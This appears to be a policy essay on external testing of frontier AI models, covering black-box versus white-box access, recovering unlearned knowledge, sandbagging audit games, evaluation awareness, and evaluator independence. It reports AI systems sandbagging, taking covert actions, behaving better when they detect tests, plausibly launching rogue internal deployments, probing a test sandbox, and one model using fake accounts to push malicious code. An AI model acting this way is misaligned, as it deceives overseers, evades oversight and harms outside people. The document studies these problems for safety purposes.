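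A test timed to the public launch can come too late for internal deployment, when the company uses the model itself. Employees may have given the model access to code and computers weeks or months earlier. OpenAI now requires Astra-based models to pass alignment tests before internal use and then go through a period of restricted access, but these are the company's own checks.

METR's early-2026 study of four developers examined internal use. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission. METR did not think the agents could make such deployments highly robust against efforts to stop them, but it expected that to become more plausible within months.

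Access to internal systems may matter even more as models appear to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and METR said it could become more worried about a later model that showed much less. Such a model might be better behaved, or training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR believes a traditional pre-release test cannot distinguish between these two cases, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

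## What experiments show about deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full argument that outside testers need more than a model's outputs. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter and may miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. A developer who knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

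Casper and colleagues set out which testing methods each kind of access allows. They concluded that audit reports should state what access the auditors had, because readers can't interpret the results without knowing it.

This argument shows that more access gives a tester more methods, and that a tester with white-box access can do everything a black-box tester can. It doesn't show how much more the tester will find, or how often the extra findings will be right. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that it works for any kind of model, carries less risk than stronger forms of access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. A finding about a model the tester has altered needs further argument before it can be applied to the product.

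### Recovering knowledge that a model seems to have lost

Some developers try to make a model safe by "unlearning", or training it to lose dangerous knowledge. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether this removes the knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, to remove biology knowledge that can be used for good or harm, which produced 65 versions of the model. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 techniques. Five changed only the model's input, and six changed its weights or activations.

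One of the best unlearning methods cut the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. Changing the input raised the score to 28% at most, while briefly training the model further raised it to as much as 66%. A tester who could only write prompts would have reported that the knowledge was gone, although most of it was easy to recover. Because the extra training was brief and the recovered scores never rose much above the original 70%, the model was probably regaining old knowledge rather than learning the biology afresh.

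The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input technique on 64 of the 65 versions. UK AISI then supplied a private input technique that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. These figures may understate the gap between black-box and deeper access, because some of the input techniques found good prompts using gradients or output probabilities, which a true black-box tester would not have.

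A fine-tuning test may overstate what users could extract from a model if they can't fine-tune it themselves. Che and colleagues propose using such a test as a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might achieve, and they found some support for this. Adding tests that alter the model to tests that only change the input modestly improved predictions of the worst input attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 when they used four predictors.

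Che and colleagues also tried nine models that other groups had fine-tuned, most of them to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but nine models were too few to show whether success with one method predicted success with the other. All the models in both experiments were derived from the same small model, so frontier models may behave differently. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected attacks, defences and scoring methods in one toolkit, which should make such tests easier to compare. It measures how well models resist tampering, not how much an evaluator gains from deeper access.

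### Detecting deliberate underperformance

A model sandbags when it conceals its true capabilities, for example by answering badly in a test of dangerous knowledge. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues set up a contest to see whether evaluators could detect this. Most of the researchers worked at UK AISI, with others from Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. They took the idea from the blind auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), and added harmless models designed to attract suspicion so that a team that flagged every model would lose.

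A red team of three or four people prepared five models. They trained two to underperform under certain conditions and left the other three harmless, though some of those three behaved oddly in some ways. A blue team of similar size, acting as outside evaluators, had to identify which models were underperforming and on which tasks. The blue team had the model weights but did not know how the red team had trained the models.

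The teams first played a trial game with simpler models. The final game had two phases with the same five models, and the blue team did not learn its first-phase results before the second began. In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, vary the prompts and check for signs of deception with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. In the second phase, it could also train the models.

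| Game | Methods | Person-hours | Harmless models flagged (of 3) | Underperforming models missed (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Transcripts and prompts | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Final, phase one | Transcripts, prompts and probes | 160 | 3 | 1 |
| Final, phase two | Training added | 80 more | 2 | 1 |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two. Calling all five harmless would have classified three correctly but missed the two that were not harmless.

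In phase one the blue team wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar was one of the two underperforming models, but nothing in its transcripts looked suspicious. The team was also 95% sure that another model, Yew, was sandbagging. Yew was a copy of a small, harmless model that the red team had made to look larger, so its ordinary mistakes made it seem too weak for its size.

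The probes, which relied on white-box access, correctly pointed to Cedar across many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless behavior in other models. The team couldn't tell the false alarms from the real signal, so it gave the probes little weight and reached the wrong conclusion.

After the team briefly trained Cedar on correct answers, its scores jumped, and the team correctly raised its estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The same approach misled the team about Oak, the other underperforming model. Oak held back only on a set of hacking tasks, and the team ran out of time before it could train on those. Training on other tasks produced no jump in Oak's hacking scores, so the team lowered its estimate that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. The researchers later found that training on the hacking tasks would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

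Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. In this game, false alarms fell from three to two, and the number of missed models stayed at one. But comparing the two phases is a poor test of the effect of access alone, because the team had white-box tools in both phases and, in the second, had 80 more hours with models it already knew.

In the game, training on the task always brought out the full ability of the underperforming models. It could not reliably identify them, because it sometimes improved the harmless models too. That may be enough for a dangerous capability evaluation, since a tester who wants to know whether a model can plan a cyberattack needs its best score and does not need to know whether an earlier low score was deliberate. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible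 sandbagging. However, it requires correct answers to train on, which are hard to produce for open-ended work such as research.

It's also unclear how far the result applies to a model that learns to sandbag by accident. The red team trained the behaviour in directly, so the models didn't need to reason about when to hold back, and nobody could have caught them by reading their chain of thought. A model that does have to reason about when to sandbag may be easier to catch, but it may also be harder to correct if it can work out how to resist the training.

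### Models that recognise tests

Even a model that hasn't been trained to hide anything can mislead evaluators if it recognises a test and behaves better because of it. A company can monitor the model in use to catch what the tests missed, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

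To see how much a model's recognition of tests could matter, let *a* be the share of test runs in which a model acts as though someone is testing it. Let *x* be its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and *y* its rate in the rest. The tester observes an overall rate of

*ax* + (1 − *a*)*y*.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs (*a* = 0.9), the tester sees misbehaviour in 0.5% of runs (0.1 × 0.05). If the model never suspects a test in ordinary use, it misbehaves 5% of the time there, ten times the rate the tester sees.

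This is a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic tried to measure something like *a* by using interpretability tools to look for audit transcripts in which the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. Anthropic's automated judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

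In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), an outsider using only prompts, gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and the paper describes it as very tentative. It does show that black-box testers can learn something about evaluation awareness, though they can't easily convince a suspicious model that a test scenario is real.

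A model doesn't always behave better when it knows it is being tested. During a UK AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer unconnected with the test to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

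Newer models behaved better. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models knew they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Outputs from the same tests can't show which explanation is right, because the models would behave well in either case.

Evaluators have already had to limit their conclusions because models may recognize that they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Apollo Research declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the model mentioned being tested so often, according to a passage from Anthropic's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on the same model and named evaluation awareness as its main concern about the alignment assessment, according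 to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*.

### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that evaluators should now assume that evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. Its best evidence comes from an experiment that Apollo and OpenAI ran on OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought and measured how often it took covert actions, meaning actions it hid from its overseers. Removing reasoning about being in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

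Because the rate moved as expected in both directions, the experiment is good evidence that evaluation awareness itself changed what o3 did. The tester had to edit the model's reasoning partway through, which standard black-box access would not have allowed. Anthropic did something similar with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, suppressing the activations associated with evaluation awareness, and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

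Apollo's second point is that a model's evaluation awareness may not appear in its chain of thought. Anthropic found evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview's written reasoning 0.8% of the time, and only in its activations 6.5% of the time. A tester who read only the reasoning would have missed most of these cases. The accuracy of the 6.5% figure depends on the tools used to read the activations. In the sandbagging game, probes, which also read activations, raised false alarms that the blue team couldn't resolve.

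Apollo recommends that outside evaluators get at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with weaker safeguards, and the model's activations. If a developer can suppress evaluation awareness during its own tests, outsiders should be able to use an equivalent method. Outsiders should have the same kinds of access the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it.

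Apollo tests models itself and would receive this access, so it has an interest in the recommendation. Its evidence also comes from developers' own experiments or from work done jointly with them. This evidence shows that white-box methods can reveal things that a model's outputs do not, but it does not show whether an outside team with less time and less knowledge of the model would use them as effectively. A stronger argument for equal access is that when a developer says it suppressed evaluation awareness and the model still behaved acceptably, an outsider with only black-box access cannot repeat the test.

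### Why the size of the benefit is still unknown

Neither Che and colleagues nor Taylor and colleagues compared teams that had equal skill and time but different levels of access. Che and colleagues compared techniques, each applied by people who knew what they were looking for. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game had one blue team and ten models, counting the trial, so a more experienced team or another week's work might have changed the result.

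A precise comparison would need far more people. Suppose white-box teams reach the right verdict 70% of the time and black-box teams 40%, a large difference. A study would need about 42 teams of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each team worked for 160 hours, as the blue team did in phase one, the study would take more than 13,000 hours of skilled work.

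Altered models are also hard to avoid in this research. In the sandbagging game, the researchers could check the blue team's answers only because they had decided in advance which models would underperform. With an ordinary frontier model, nobody knows the right answers, so when white-box testers report something that black-box testers missed, it may be a real finding or a false alarm.

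## When an evaluator counts as independent

Readers of an external evaluation usually can't check its findings, so they have to trust the evaluator's judgement. That is harder if the developer can reward the evaluator for a favourable finding or punish it for an unfavourable one. An external evaluator is independent to the extent that the developer can't do either.

Suppose an evaluator expects $2 million of future work from a developer, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing that work by 30 percentage points. A critical report would then cost the evaluator $600,000 on average. A falsely favourable report would cost it $5 million in lost reputation if anyone found out, but the chance of that is only 5%, so the average cost is $250,000. An evaluator who cared only about money would therefore write the falsely favourable report.

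In general, honesty pays when

*pL* > *qV*,

where *p* is the chance that someone detects a false report, *L* is what the evaluator then loses, *V* is the value of its future dealings with the developer, and *q* is how much criticism raises the chance of losing them. These figures are invented, and most evaluators care about more than money. But the inequality shows two ways to protect honesty. One is to weaken the developer's hold over the evaluator's future (a lower *q* or *V*). The other is to check the evaluator's work more often. If the chance of detection rose to 20%, dishonesty would cost $1 million on average and honesty would pay.

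### Five kinds of influence

Money is the most obvious influence. A fee that depends on the result is the worst kind, but a flat fee also creates pressure if the evaluator hopes for another contract. Payment can also be in kind. METR takes no fees from developers for its tests, but it acknowledges that several have given it free tokens, in effect free use of their models, for "evaluations, research, and engineering". The tokens for its other research are closer to a gift, since it doesn't need them to run the tests.

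A developer can also influence the result by choosing the evaluator. Suppose three honest evaluators would reach slightly different conclusions about the same model. If the developer always hires the one who tends to find the least danger, the published record will be too reassuring.

Control over publication can have the same effect. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about it. If a company blocks only the bad reports, the public can get the wrong overall picture even if every published report is accurate. Evaluators can partly address this by disclosing whether redactions affect their conclusions. In its report on four developers' internal models, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

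The developer can usually end the evaluator's access or decline to invite it back. An evaluator that takes no money may still fear this, because it can't do its work without access.

The last kind of influence is personal. An evaluator may have friends on the company's staff, own shares in it, have worked there, or hope to work there in the future. Friendship can lead evaluators to soften a report without meaning to.

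A company may pay an evaluator and still leave it full control over what it publishes, or it may require even an unpaid evaluator to get permission before publishing anything.

### What evaluators have proposed

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve organisations that sets standards for outside testing. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among the first to adopt it.

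Under AEF-1, the developer must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The checklist covers shareholdings and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, goes further. It has more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as staff of several evaluators that might do the work. They set five minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside a company:

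1. **Independence.** Developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control, and discloses and mitigates conflicts of interest.
2. **A range of views.** Developers should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with company staff.
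3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Developers may redact only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
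5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments can see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The fourth condition is meant to cover retaliation in general, but its two specific protections concern lawsuits and funding. Neither would help an evaluator whom the company stops inviting.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds several loopholes in AEF-1. The checklist item on employment covers only simultaneous work, so it misses someone who left the company last month or is discussing a job there. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, for example, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR correctly answered "No" on simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in the same publication. But according to Bak-Coleman, the checklist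 for METR's report on four developers omits one contributor's recent employment at OpenAI.

Other fields have closed this gap with a time limit. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

AEF-1's clause on control has a similar problem, because it covers only the developer whose model is under test. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the arrangement. The worry would be that Goodfire is biased against OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. For their medical guidelines, American heart associations let panel members with links to a competing product join the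 discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

A few extra lines in a checklist could narrow these gaps. The developer's power over future access is harder to deal with, because an evaluator can disclose that it hopes to be invited back, but disclosure doesn't remove that incentive.

### METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as an example of an evaluator that could work inside AI companies, and compared the role to that of supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough for this role. METR's finances do look fairly secure, as its *Updates* page records commitments of around $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026.

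Gyges begins with METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it had to meet the rules for accountants.

Gyges then traces some of METR's money back to investors in Anthropic. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, an American research organisation. The programme got its money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the RAND money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

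METR is also small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

The funding chain is the weakest part of this argument. If the $10 million was part of the $71 million, it was about 14% of the total, and a donor's shares in Anthropic do not show that the donor would punish METR for a critical report. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a broader version of the argument about the Forum's members. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former company employees have sold theirs, but answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions and that the public would not accept the same structure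 if the companies sold oil or tobacco.

The social ties are a more serious problem. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff should write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust the assessment materially less after reading them. This is a sensible test, but METR applies it to itself, and people who share an office with company staff may misjudge how the arrangement looks to a stranger. But much of the experience of testing frontier models is in and around the companies that build them, so a ban on all such ties would leave few qualified evaluators. Recusal and a waiting period after leaving a company would exclude fewer of them.

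On authority, METR partly agrees with its critic, as its warning about the limits of its GPT-5.6 Sol test showed.

METR's critical reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports are also evidence that it isn't only trying to please the company. But both times METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, so the reviews don't show what it would do if an honest verdict might delay a major release.

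### Accenture

Accenture, a large consultancy, raises different problems. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) appeared on the same day as the Forum's letter. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead work that includes red teaming, alignment assessments and safeguard testing. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years.

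Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Forum's first condition is that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer, and the largest deployment of a major product seems significant.

Under criteria Anthropic published in October, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has a better case on financial independence because its revenue is about $70 billion a year. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would bring in $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of revenue. Losing that would hurt Accenture less than losing a main donor would hurt a small nonprofit. It might hurt Faculty much more, though, and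 the people who write the reports may work there. Accenture also depends on Anthropic operationally, because its engineers rely on Claude Code.

Accenture can supply far more staff than METR, which answers Gyges's complaint about numbers. Anthropic has also acknowledged the problem with payment, saying that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. Until one does, Accenture will be evaluating a company that is both its client and its supplier.

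### A government institute without a right of entry

UK AISI avoids most of the financial problems because taxpayers fund it, its staff are public employees, and no developer can reduce its budget. But developers give it access to models before release voluntarily, which is why Anthropic could leave it out of the testing of Mythos 5.1. There is no public evidence that Anthropic did this to punish the institute, but an institute may hesitate to publish something embarrassing if it knows the developer can stop cooperating.

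A government also has reasons to stay on good terms with developers. In February 2025 the British department that runs the institute signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The agreement did not stop the institute from later publishing an unflattering investigation of Mythos 5. A legal right of access would prevent developers from excluding the institute, though ministers could still influence what it tests or publishes.

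### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best experimental evidence on how auditors respond to pay comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator. Many plants there had to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

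The economists randomly chose 233 of 473 plants to move to a new system for two years, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy in these checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in chimney smoke), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

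Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. In terms of the inequality above, random assignment and central payment reduced *q*, the repeated measurements raised *p*, and pay for accuracy raised *L*. Because most of these changes took effect together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of central payment.

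The experiment shows that auditors chosen and paid by the companies they check can misreport on a large scale, and that changing their incentives can correct much of it. It doesn't show that AI evaluators misreport, and nobody has found them falsifying results in this way.

Some of the remedy would be easy to copy, since a second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests on the same saved version of a model. But much of an AI evaluation is judgement, such as METR's conclusion that a risk is "very low", and nobody can remeasure a judgement the way they can remeasure chimney smoke.

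Random assignment would be harder, because AI evaluators often aren't interchangeable the way the auditors in Gujarat were. SecureBio studies biological risks and Apollo Research looks for deception, so a lottery between them would make little sense. A lottery among two or three groups qualified to test for the same risk might work. Developers would also have to accept the result, since most access to frontier models depends on their consent, whereas the law required the plants in Gujarat to undergo an audit.

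Two proposals would change who pays evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* recommends that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, organising the first contributions. This would weaken the link between a company's payments and the evaluation of its model. But developers share an interest in lenient evaluations, so it would matter who controlled the fund. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an independent clearinghouse that would both fund and accredit evaluators, which would also address developers' power to choose their own evaluators.

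### Financial auditors and the checks on them

Brundage and colleagues observe that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than companies' financial statements. The United States tightened its rules on auditor independence after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company that hid large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it audited strictly. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring and paying the auditor, required the lead audit partners to rotate, and imposed a one-year wait before a member of the audit team could take a top finance job at the client.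 It also created a public board to inspect auditors. The audited company still pays its auditor, however, so the original conflict of interest remains, subject to these restrictions and inspections.

Some of these rules would apply to the cases above. A ban on other services would target firms in Accenture's position, although Accenture buys from Anthropic as well as selling to it. A waiting period would cover evaluators who discuss jobs with the developer they are assessing, if it began when the talks did.

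AI evaluation has no equivalent of the inspection board. In *Schellman CEO*, published in *Fortune* in November 2026, Desai (2026) objects that the White House accord of September 2026, in which developers agreed to outside assessment, does not specify what independence means, who is qualified to assess, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. As an example of a conflict of interest, she describes a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and later assesses them. Her remedies include disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, independent review of the evaluators' work and, where appropriate, accreditation.

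Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses. Her company would gain if accreditation were required, while small research groups might struggle with the cost. Her argument for reviewing evaluators' work is stronger than her argument for accreditation. Repeated measurements were part of the system that made auditors in Gujarat more truthful, but the experiment did not test accreditation.

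## Government institutes, nonprofits, firms and open researchers as testers

An evaluator that is independent of a developer may still be unable to test its models properly. A university biologist with no ties to any AI company may not be allowed to read the classified material needed to test a model for weapons capabilities, while a government scientist who is allowed to read it may answer to a minister who wants the company's goodwill. The table compares what is typical of four kinds of tester, though individual organisations differ.

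| | Government institute | Nonprofit | Commercial firm | Open researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Weapons and intelligence knowledge, some leading AI researchers | Deep in one or two risks | Strong on security and compliance, varies on AI | Very wide, uneven in quality |
| Security clearance | Yes | Few staff | Some staff, mainly at defence contractors | Rare |
| Pay and staffing | Public salaries, budget set by politicians | Small teams, mostly paid by donors | Can add staff quickly | Grants, university posts or unpaid time |
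| Speed | Fast with prepared tests | Fast within its specialty | Fast if someone pays | Fast after release, rarely involved before it |
| Freedom from political pressure | Weak | Fairly strong | Weaker if it wants government contracts | Fairly strong |
| Freedom from the developer | No fees, but access often needs consent | Varies with funding, and access needs consent | Weak if the developer pays | Strong, unless special access is needed |
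| Breadth of view | Mainly national security | Narrow | Whole company, if hired for an audit | Broadest |

Government institutes do not always have more money than nonprofits. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, part of it from a loan. METR raised more than four times as much in six months, although that money may cover several years. UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

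Government testers can work quickly. UK AISI designs and approves its tests, and drafts its reports, before a model arrives. Under its 2024 plan, light automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result triggers a second round of one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests take several weeks more. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which was enough time for the light tests but not for the follow-up.

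### UK AISI's record

UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Its publications cover pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, both run jointly with its American counterpart, and alignment tests on a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 a year later. By July 2026 it was also attacking the monitoring systems that developers use inside their own companies, which requires more than access to a finished model.

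The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the best safeguards are getting harder to defeat. For some kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak a model differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Expert effort may not remain a good measure of a safeguard's strength for long, because in February 2026 AISI published an automated attack that generates jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and a program may need much less time than an expert to break the same safeguard.

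OpenAI said in September 2025 that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some led to engineering fixes. Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. These fixes are useful, but they don't show that a developer would delay or cancel a release on the institute's advice.

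Government testing can also cause harm. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents that acted against a real software project during the institute's July 2026 test came from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Three months earlier, an AI agent in a closed test environment at the institute worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff. The institute announced tighter security for its tests in October. Anyone who runs hacking tests with the safeguards off needs that kind of security, which a small research group may find hard to afford.

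### CAISI's record

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In February 2025, after reports of up to 500 planned layoffs at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Fortune (2025) called the institute "effectively done for". But in June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as CAISI. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

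CAISI has had good access. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and experts from other agencies can take part. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments.

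The public knows much less about what CAISI found. One exception is a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in it and, by combining them with a method of tricking the AI itself, had been able to take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

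In 2026 the centre lost much of its independence from the White House:

- **April.** The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.
- **June.** Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put a new executive order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.
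- **July.** The next director, Chris Fall, left after three months.
- **October.** The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
- **November.** PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices.

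Politicians from both parties objected. Republican Senator Ted Budd called for CAISI to resume publishing its research (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Democratic Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had no permanent director and asked why it no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

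ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) went further and overstated the case by saying that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's news list includes draft guidance on measuring uplift, open for comment until February 2027, and assessments of several Chinese models released after the June order. One of these, a joint study with UK AISI, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in hacking but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The assessments listed since June are all of Chinese models, so Americans cannot read their government's view of the models most of them use.

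CAISI also seems to have had little influence on the biggest decisions. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but the outcome depended more on a contest among the president's advisers. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, so its greater influence probably comes from its budget, staff and ties to the rest of government.

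### METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio

The best-known nonprofits each concentrate on one kind of risk: METR on loss of control, Apollo Research on deception and SecureBio on biology. This lets a small team develop skills that a general auditor would lack. METR used such skills to review Anthropic's risk reports, and SecureBio used them to create its virology test. But none of the three specialises in chemical weapons or in harm to ordinary users.

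Apollo has come closest to advising against a release. In 2025 it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, which schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. According to its system card, Anthropic largely fixed the underlying problem before releasing the final version. Anthropic had found related faults itself, so it is unclear how much Apollo's advice mattered.

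### Two frameworks for choosing a tester

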